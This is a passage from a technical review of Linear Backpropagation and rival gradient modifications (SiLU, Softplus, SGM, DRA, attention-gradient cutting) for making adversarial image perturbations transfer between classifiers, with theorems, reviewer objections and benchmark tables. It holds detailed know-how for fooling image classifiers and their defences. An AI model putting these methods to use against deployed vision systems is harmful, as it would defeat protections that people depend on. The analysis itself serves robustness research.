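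Starting the linearisation very late barely changes the gradient, while starting at the first layer discards all the information the gates carry about the image. The random-network model from earlier sections suggests that even LinBP's starting point is drastic. On VGG-19 it linearises the last two blocks, which contain eight convolutional layers, and dropping eight layers of half-open gates would leave a cosine of only 0.06 with the true gradient. Since one step of LinBP attacks VGG-19 better than one step with the true gradient, the trained network must again be far from that model.

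### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper and published its four reviews. The most critical reviewer objected that a budget of 0.1 is unusually large, that each dataset had only one source network, and that I-FGSM is a weak baseline compared with momentum attacks. In a supplement, Guo and colleagues added experiments with PGD as the base attack. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 8/255, PGD alone averaged 29.9%, ILA 41.6% and LinBP 55.9%. With Inception v3 as the source, LinBP led ILA by only 51.4% to 49.1%, and at a budget of 4/255 ILA led by 23.0% to 19.9%. LinBP's advantage over plain PGD therefore holds for a second source, but its advantage over ILA is less secure.

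An independent test three years later addresses the question of the baseline. Wang and colleagues, whose work on the max-pooling derivative came up earlier, also ran LinBP from ResNet-50 with several base attacks at a budget of 8. VMI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that also corrects each gradient for how much gradients vary nearby. Averaging their results over the six victims without adversarial training gives:

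| Base attack | Unmodified | With SGM | With LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 33.8% | 37.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.7% | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 50.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

LinBP improves every base attack tested, but its gain shrinks from 15 points to 6 as the base attack gets stronger, and with VMI-FGSM it does worse than SGM. The choice of baseline therefore matters, as the reviewer said. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, and Wang and colleagues both propose a further refinement, which replaces the constant derivative of 1 with a smooth curve.

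A second reviewer asked for tests on victim models trained to resist attacks. Against an adversarially trained ResNet, LinBP produced an error rate of 37.1% at a budget of 0.03, barely above ILA's 36.6%. At a budget of 0.1 the gap widened to 48.6% against 42.3%. Another reviewer asked why only the last blocks should be linear. The authors pointed to their comparison of starting layers, which shows what works on two networks but doesn't explain why it works.

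The remaining objection was about the paper's motivation. Guo and colleagues say they are testing a hypothesis by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. One reviewer, who otherwise liked the paper, took the 2014 argument to be that linearity explains why adversarial examples exist and why one perturbation works on many images, while transfer between networks also requires that the networks learn similar functions. The published paper kept its original wording. The NeurIPS meta-review still recorded a consensus that the experiments were sufficient.

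### A theorem about convergence

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, asked whether LinBP also helps when the attacker knows the victim's weights. They analyse a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = V·ReLU(Wx),

whose weights all come independently from a standard normal distribution. They assume that there is an optimal adversarial example x⋆ and that the attacker's loss is half the squared distance between g(x) and g(x⋆). The attacker reduces this loss by taking gradient steps and clipping the result to the budget.

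The true gradient is

WᵀD(x)VᵀV[D(x)Wx − D(x⋆)Wx⋆].

LinBP removes the first D(x), which comes from the backward pass, and keeps the two gate matrices in the bracket, which come from running the network on x and x⋆. Averaged over the random weights, and leaving out a common constant, the gradients are

LinBP: ½(x − x⋆)

True gradient: ½(x − x⋆) + (1/2π)·(θx⋆ − (‖x⋆‖/‖x‖)·sin θ·x),

where θ is the angle between x and x⋆. The factor of ½ appears because a random unit is open for half of all inputs. The extra term appears because a unit passes information about x⋆ into the true gradient only if it is open at both x and x⋆. LinBP lifts the requirement that it be open at x, so its average step heads straight for x⋆.

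For x = (1, 0) and x⋆ = (0, 1), LinBP's average gradient is (0.5, −0.5), while the true gradient averages (0.34, −0.25). The true gradient is 40% shorter and points 9° away from the direct route, so the two differ mainly in length in this example. Their signs are the same, so an attack that uses only the signs, such as I-FGSM, would take the same step with either.

According to the theorem, after any number of steps LinBP's example is on average at least as close to x⋆ as the one from the true gradient, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The starting image and x⋆ must have normally distributed entries, and the steps must be small enough that the accumulated effect of the extra term never exceeds the remaining distance in any entry. Li and colleagues have no simple formula for how small the steps must be, but they note that the condition is easier to meet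 when the attack takes few steps.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to an actual network, because it uses the expected gradient at every step, as if the weights were redrawn each time. In a real attack the weights stay fixed, and after the first step the image depends on them. A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how much this can matter. It used 100 inputs but only 20 hidden units, so every gradient is a combination of 20 weight vectors and cannot point straight at an arbitrary x⋆. LinBP still got closer to x⋆ than standard backpropagation over 100 steps, averaged over ten random draws. Its gradients were about 1.65 times as long, but the advantage remained when the researchers scaled both gradients to the same length.

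### From the theorem to real classifiers

The theorem's most realistic assumption is that steps are small, since attacks usually take a modest number of small steps. The other assumptions are less realistic. Trained weights are not independent normal numbers, and classifiers have many more layers than the theorem assumes. The attacker also doesn't know an optimal example to aim for. A normal attack raises the loss for the true class, and many different images would serve equally well. Even in the simulation, x⋆ is hardly a valid adversarial example, because under the distributions used there, about 92% of its entries lie further from the starting image than the budget of 0.25 allows.

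LinBP's advantage was less reliable in training, which takes many more steps. Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a one-layer network, and LinBP sped up early training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. By the end, however, it was only comparable to ordinary backpropagation, and it was no better when the gradients had equal length. With a tenfold higher learning rate, LeNet-5 converged with the true gradient but not with LinBP. This is consistent with the instability that Yin and colleagues found when they used the identity as a substitute.

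For attacks, the more direct evidence is a white-box test on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 0.05 on four trained networks:

| Steps and gradient | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, true gradient | 71.4% | 67.0% | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| 5, LinBP | 97.8% | 90.2% | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| 10, true gradient | 91.0% | 86.3% | 82.9% | 98.6% |
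| 10, LinBP | 99.9% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 100% |

The attack normalises each step, so the length of the gradient had no effect. LinBP's directions were therefore better for a short attack, even against the network used to compute them. Five steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.039, so the budget did not limit the attacks in the first two rows, and the comparison there is only of speed. After 500 steps, both methods succeeded on every image.

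The supplement by Guo and colleagues contains white-box results that are less favourable to LinBP. With Inception v3 as the source and a budget of 4 out of 255, PGD fooled Inception v3 itself on 99.96% of images with the true gradient and 96.3% with LinBP. The gap was much larger for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network predicts a class the attacker has chosen. At a budget of 16, the true gradient succeeded on 99.98% of images and LinBP on 4.3%. On ResNet-50, the same targeted attack with LinBP succeeded on 99.2%, so whether LinBP works for targeted attacks seems to depend on the architecture. These attacks are the closest practical counterpart to the theorem's setting, because they have to steer the network towards a particular output.

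## Why linearising the gradient helps transfer: the competing explanations

Guo and colleagues attribute LinBP's success to an idea they trace to Goodfellow, that adversarial examples transfer because deep networks "resemble linear models trained on the same dataset". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A network's scores respond almost linearly to small changes in the input.
- Damaging perturbations line up with the weights of this linear response, which are the rows of J(x).
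- Networks trained separately on the same data end up with similar rows.
- A more linear source should therefore produce perturbations that transfer better.

### Linear near an object, perhaps not elsewhere

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested whether three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) respond linearly to adversarial perturbations. For each image x, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that pushed the true class out of the network's top five guesses. They then drew a straight line from the true class's score at x to its score at x + 2r and measured how far the score at x + r lay from it. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those from assuming that the network applies one linear map to all inputs, in which case adding r would change the score by the network's score for r alone. The networks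 are therefore close to linear around an image, but with different weights for different images.

They also split each perturbation into the parts inside and outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. On AlexNet, the inside part lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. With only the outside part, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. Luo and colleagues conclude that networks are locally linear where they recognise an object and may be nonlinear elsewhere. They suggest that ReLUs are the reason, since a ReLU is linear only while its unit is active. This masking test is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the line test, because a background with a small but linear effect on the score would give the same result.

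FGSM aligns the perturbation with J(x) by construction, but the alignment is fragile. When Luo and colleagues cropped the perturbed images around the object, VGG's top-five accuracy rose from 0.6% to 83%, close to its 85% on clean images. They had used the smallest perturbations that fooled the network, so a slight misalignment was enough to make them fail. Perturbations had to be five to eight times as large to fool the networks after a crop.

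The claim that networks are similar has the weakest support. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so comparing individual weights is pointless, and researchers usually test similarity by measuring transfer itself. Barely visible perturbations lowered accuracy to between 10% and 20% on the network used to compute them, but only to between 40% and 60% on the most affected of the other networks. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work found stronger transfer on handwritten digits, and suggest that ImageNet networks differ more from one another.

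### Why the conclusion needs another assumption

Even if all three premises are true, a more linear source doesn't necessarily transfer better. Suppose the gradients of two networks share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 3, with all three components perpendicular. The cosine between the gradients is then 0.1. Linearising the source raises the cosine to 0.18 if it halves only the source's own component, but leaves it at 0.1 if it halves the shared component as well.

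So the argument also depends on linearisation removing more of what is specific to the source than of what networks share. Guo and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially verified" by their experiments, in which deleting some ReLUs helped but deleting more did not always help further. The rival explanations share the premise that LinBP makes the gradient less specific to the source, but differ on which property of its backward pass is responsible.

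### Restoring lost gradient information

In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed that the true derivative transfers poorly because it discards information. An inactive ReLU multiplies the gradient by zero, so the gradient at the image omits any effect that unit could have on the loss. In one experiment they randomly set more of ResNet-50's gradient to zero, and transfer fell. In another they replaced more and more of the zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones, and transfer kept improving until all were replaced, which is the LinBP rule. The first experiment is weak evidence, because random deletions would damage any useful gradient. The second fits the linearity hypothesis equally well, because replacing a zero with a one both restores gradient and removes a nonlinearity.

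Their own method keeps some dependence on the unit's input z. It replaces the ReLU derivative with that of SiLU, the function z·σ(z), also called Swish:

σ(z)·(1 + z·(1 − σ(z))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The table compares it with the other derivatives in this dispute:

| Input to the unit | ReLU | LinBP | Softplus, β = 0.5 | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
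| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.09 |

SiLU restores gradient mainly to units that are close to switching on. For inputs below about −1.3, its derivative is slightly negative. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, closed units get an average derivative of 0.19, compared with 1 under LinBP. Yet in the test on Inception-v3 described earlier, replacing only ReLU's derivative with SiLU's beat LinBP by about 2 percentage points with PGD and 6 with MI-FGSM. Restoring more gradient is therefore not always better, and it seems to matter which units receive it.

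Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, had already drawn this distinction between two errors in the ReLU derivative. In "wrong blocking", a unit sits just below zero and switching it on would raise the loss, but its derivative is zero, so the gradient omits this effect. In "over transmission", a unit sits just above zero and the attack pushes it down, so it soon switches off and pushing it further has no effect. Their method ranks the units by how badly each error affects them and corrects only a small share. They warn against replacing the activation function everywhere, because this would add many gradients that don't match the original ones.

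The toy network at (1, 2), where the input to h₂ is −1, is a case of wrong blocking. LinBP's gradient, (−1, 3), leads the attacker to switch h₂ on. With SiLU's derivative, h₂ contributes only 7% of its full gradient, giving (0.94, 1.23). This has the same signs as the true gradient, so the attacker leaves h₂ off. SiLU's derivative helps only with units whose inputs are much closer to zero.

Comparing two derivatives that restore the same total gradient could separate the effect of recovering lost information from the effect of linearity. One would spread the gradient evenly over all closed units, and the other would give more to units with inputs near zero. If linearity explains the better transfer, the even spread should transfer better. The comparison on Inception-v3 suggests the opposite, but it covers only one victim model and the totals were not equal.

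### A derivative without a jump

Zhang and colleagues suspected that LinBP helps because it is smooth rather than because it is linear. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero, which could make gradients unstable, whereas LinBP's derivative is constant. To test this directly, they replaced the ReLU's derivative with that of Softplus, σ(βz), which approaches the ReLU's step when β is very large and a constant ½ when β approaches zero.

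They used β = 0.5 with VGG-19 as the source on ImageNet, and changed the derivative in a varying number of the later ReLUs. Plain I-FGSM succeeded on an average of 37.7% of images over six victims. The modified versions gave:

| ReLUs changed | LinBP | Softplus derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.6% |

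Zhang and colleagues conclude that LinBP's success "should not be attributed to the linearity hypothesis". The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that more linear is better, but the linear derivative did better than the smooth one with one or three ReLUs. The success rates for single victims are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

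On ResNet-50, part of the Softplus derivative's advantage over LinBP comes from how the residual branches are weighted. At a budget of 0.03 and without rescaling these branches, the Softplus derivative averaged 59.6% and LinBP 31.0%, slightly below plain I-FGSM. With rescaling, they averaged 66.4% and 56.4%, which closed about two thirds of the gap. Softplus needs less correction because its derivative averages ½ for inputs that are symmetric around zero, which is the right slope for a unit that is on half the time.

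The Softplus derivative also differs from LinBP's because it is smaller for negative inputs than for positive ones, so it keeps some information about the gates. A fairer test of smoothness would use a derivative of 0.4 for closed units and 0.6 for open ones. For normally distributed inputs, this passes on about as much gradient as Softplus with β = 0.5, but it still jumps at zero. If the resulting perturbations transferred just as well, smoothness would be unnecessary. The reverse test would use Softplus with a large β, which is smooth but restores almost none of the lost gradient. If transfer still improved, that would favour smoothness over gradient recovery as the explanation.

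An attacker can also smooth the gradient without changing the ReLUs. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that averaging the gradient over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise limits how quickly the gradient can change, and that stronger noise makes it smoother. The paper argues that a smoother gradient depends less on the source model's peculiarities. This is good reason to think that smoothness can help transfer, but not that it explains why LinBP does.

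The smoothness and linearity explanations hardly conflict when applied to the loss. If the gradient changes slowly from point to point, the loss is nearly linear over short distances, and the local linearity error γ is small. Zhang and colleagues' objection applies to the derivative of a single unit, which can be smooth without being constant.

### Gradients that follow the data

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, 2022) offers another hypothesis, which is that a perturbation transfers when it moves an image away from the distribution of its class. Different networks are trained on similar images, so they should all perform poorly on an image unlike any other in its class.

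An ordinary attack does not aim for this. It lowers p(y|x), the probability that the source gives to the true class y. The quantity that describes how typical an image is of its class is p(x|y), and by Bayes' rule the gradients of the two are related by

∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(y|x) + ∇log p(x).

The last term describes how typical the image is of images in general, which classifier training does not directly train the model to represent. Zhu's Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) therefore fine-tunes the source model to bring its gradient of log p(y|x) close to the data's gradient of log p(x|y). Attacking the fine-tuned model then pushes the image towards regions where images of its class are rare.

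The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) seeks a similar alignment without retraining. It replaces the ReLUs with Softplus, with parameter β, and scales the residual branches by a factor λ. An automated search picks the β and λ that best align the attack with the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues make the same kind of change but justify it differently, so we can't tell from IAA's success whether smoothness or alignment improves transfer.

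Testing transfer to victims trained on different photographs of the same classes could help separate these explanations. If alignment with the data explains the gain, the gain should shrink as the victim's training images become less like the source's. The linearity argument also gives reason to expect this, because it assumes that networks trained on the same data learn similar weights. Smoothness and the recovery of lost gradient do not, because they are properties of the source alone. To separate linearity from alignment, one could measure γ on the source before and after Zhu's fine-tuning. If transfer improved while γ stayed the same, the benefit of alignment would not depend on increased linearity.

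Awad and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transfer better from adversarially trained source models. This result could support either the linearity or the smoothness explanation, because adversarial training changes both properties together.

### Interactions between pixels

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* looks at how the parts of a perturbation work together. Suppose that changing one pixel raises the loss by 1, changing another raises it by 2, and changing both raises it by 5. The interaction between the two pixels is then 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. The full measure comes from game theory. For pixels a and b, let v(S) be the rise in loss when the attacker perturbs only the pixels in a set S. The interaction is the average of

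v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

over sets S of the other pixels, with sets of every size counting equally. In practice, the researchers divided each perturbation into a 16 by 16 grid of regions instead of using single pixels.

If a quadratic function approximates the loss well, the interaction between pixels a and b is rₐHₐᵦrᵦ, where r is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The sum over all pairs, including each pixel with itself, is rᵀHr. A linear loss has no interactions because H is zero.

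The proposed link between pixel interactions and transfer is the source network's second most likely class. If the source ranks "dog" a close second for a cat image, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", and the perturbed pixels interact strongly. Another network may rank "horse" second, and the perturbation is then partly wasted. When the source spreads its remaining probability more evenly, the attack has to lower the score for "cat" itself, which works on any network. In tests on 50 ImageNet images with two ResNets and two DenseNets, perturbations of equal length did transfer worse when their interactions were larger.

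The paper also proves that LinBP's perturbations have interactions no larger than those of an ordinary multi-step attack's perturbations of the same Euclidean length. The proof covers a simplified LinBP with two classes, a quadratic loss, gates that never change, no sign operation or clipping, and infinitely many tiny steps.

These assumptions make the result almost automatic. With fixed gates, the score that separates the two classes is w·x plus a constant, where w is the vector of effective weights at the image. If p is the probability of one class, then H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ and the total interaction is

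p(1 − p)(w·r)².

The true gradient always points along w, and a perturbation in that direction has the largest interactions possible for its length. Perturbations in any other direction have smaller interactions, whether they come from LinBP or random noise. Noise barely transfers, so small interactions are not enough for transfer. Assuming fixed gates also excludes a likely reason for LinBP's success, which is that it can account for gates that will open.

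A more direct test is to penalise interactions while computing the perturbation. The paper reports that this improves transfer. In the benchmark described next, however, this interaction-reduced attack did about as well as the momentum attack without the penalty. One could separate interactions from each of the other explanations by comparing perturbations with the same length and total interaction. If those from LinBP, a smoothed gradient or an aligned source still transferred better, interactions would not be the cause.

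### The methods on common ground

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran the methods under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source model, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 images. The momentum baseline is MI-FGSM, and the other methods in the table build on it. The overall average covers ResNet-50 itself, seven undefended victims and five defences. PiT and Visformer are transformers, though Visformer also contains convolutions.

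| Method | Overall | VGG-16 | Visformer | PiT | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum baseline | 38.3% | 57.9% | 26.2% | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 73.2% | 41.1% | 33.5% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 87.7% | 44.0% | 22.7% | 33.2% |
| IAA, with Softplus | 48.1% | 81.7% | 41.9% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| SiLU and softmax derivatives | 66.5% | 96.9% | 75.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| DRA, fine-tuned to the data | 86.4% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

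SGM leaves every gate in place, yet its overall average almost equals LinBP's, so a gain of this size does not require linearity. Softplus adds only 1.5 points to LinBP's average here, much less than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though IAA chooses β differently.

DRA's lead is the best evidence for alignment with the data, especially against the defences, where LinBP improves on the baseline by less than 2 points. But DRA is also the only method in the table that retrains the source model's weights, which may have made the model's gradients smoother. The SiLU method is also confounded, because it changes the max-pooling derivative too.

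Attacks that average gradients over nearby images are strong without any change to the backward pass. The best of them, MEF, reached 77.5% by searching for flat regions of the loss, where small shifts of the image barely change the loss. This is stronger evidence that smoothness of the loss is a cause of transfer than any result with Softplus.

All these figures come from one source network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests with a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the source can overestimate transfer, and that merely choosing another source can also produce high success rates. The ranking might differ with another source.

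LinBP's uneven gains bear on the claim that networks learn similar weights. It gained 30 points on VGG-16, 18 on Visformer and almost nothing on PiT. One interpretation is that ignoring the gates brings out what convolutional networks have in common, which helps little against a network built differently. But LinBP also gained 9 points on Swin, another transformer, which fits this interpretation less well. The SiLU and softmax method fooled PiT on half the images, so attacks from a convolutional source can transfer to it.

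### What replaces linearisation in transformers

When the source model is a vision transformer, there is less to linearise. Its blocks combine attention, which mixes information across image patches, with a small fully connected network. That network typically uses GELU, a smooth activation function similar to SiLU, instead of ReLU. GELU's derivative has no jump and lets some gradient through for slightly negative inputs, so the transformer already has most of what Softplus or SiLU adds to a ResNet.

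Attention is nonlinear in a different way. It computes three matrices from the tokens, Q, K and V, and outputs

AV, with A = softmax(QKᵀ/√D),

where D is the length of each token's vector. The attention map A determines how much each token takes from every other, and it depends on the image. Deleting the softmax does not make this linear, because the output would still be a product of Q, K and V, and so roughly cubic in the input. No activation function stands between the layer and a fixed matrix, as the ReLU does in VGG.

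An attacker can still run the network normally and treat A as a constant in the backward pass, which makes the output linear in V. The PNAPO method does this by cutting off all gradients through the attention maps. It is the closest counterpart to LinBP, although it was designed to avoid overfitting to the source model. Another method, TGR, removes only the most extreme gradients in each block.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the forward pass and keep the backward rules as they are. They multiply some attention maps by random numbers and apply the softmax again, which pushes many entries close to 0 or 1. The softmax is nearly flat there, so most of the gradient through those maps vanishes. They also blend each token with its values from earlier steps of the attack. Averaged over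 13 victim models, their method was up to 7.0 points better than the best method that changes only the backward pass.

These methods work by discarding some of the gradient, which limits the lost-information explanation. Ren and colleagues found that even dropping a few whole attention blocks improved transfer, though dropping too many could harm it. Discarding gradient hurts transfer at a ReLU that is about to switch on but can help in an attention map. This would make sense if the gradient at the ReLU carries information that other networks share, while the gradient through the attention map is mostly specific to the source network.
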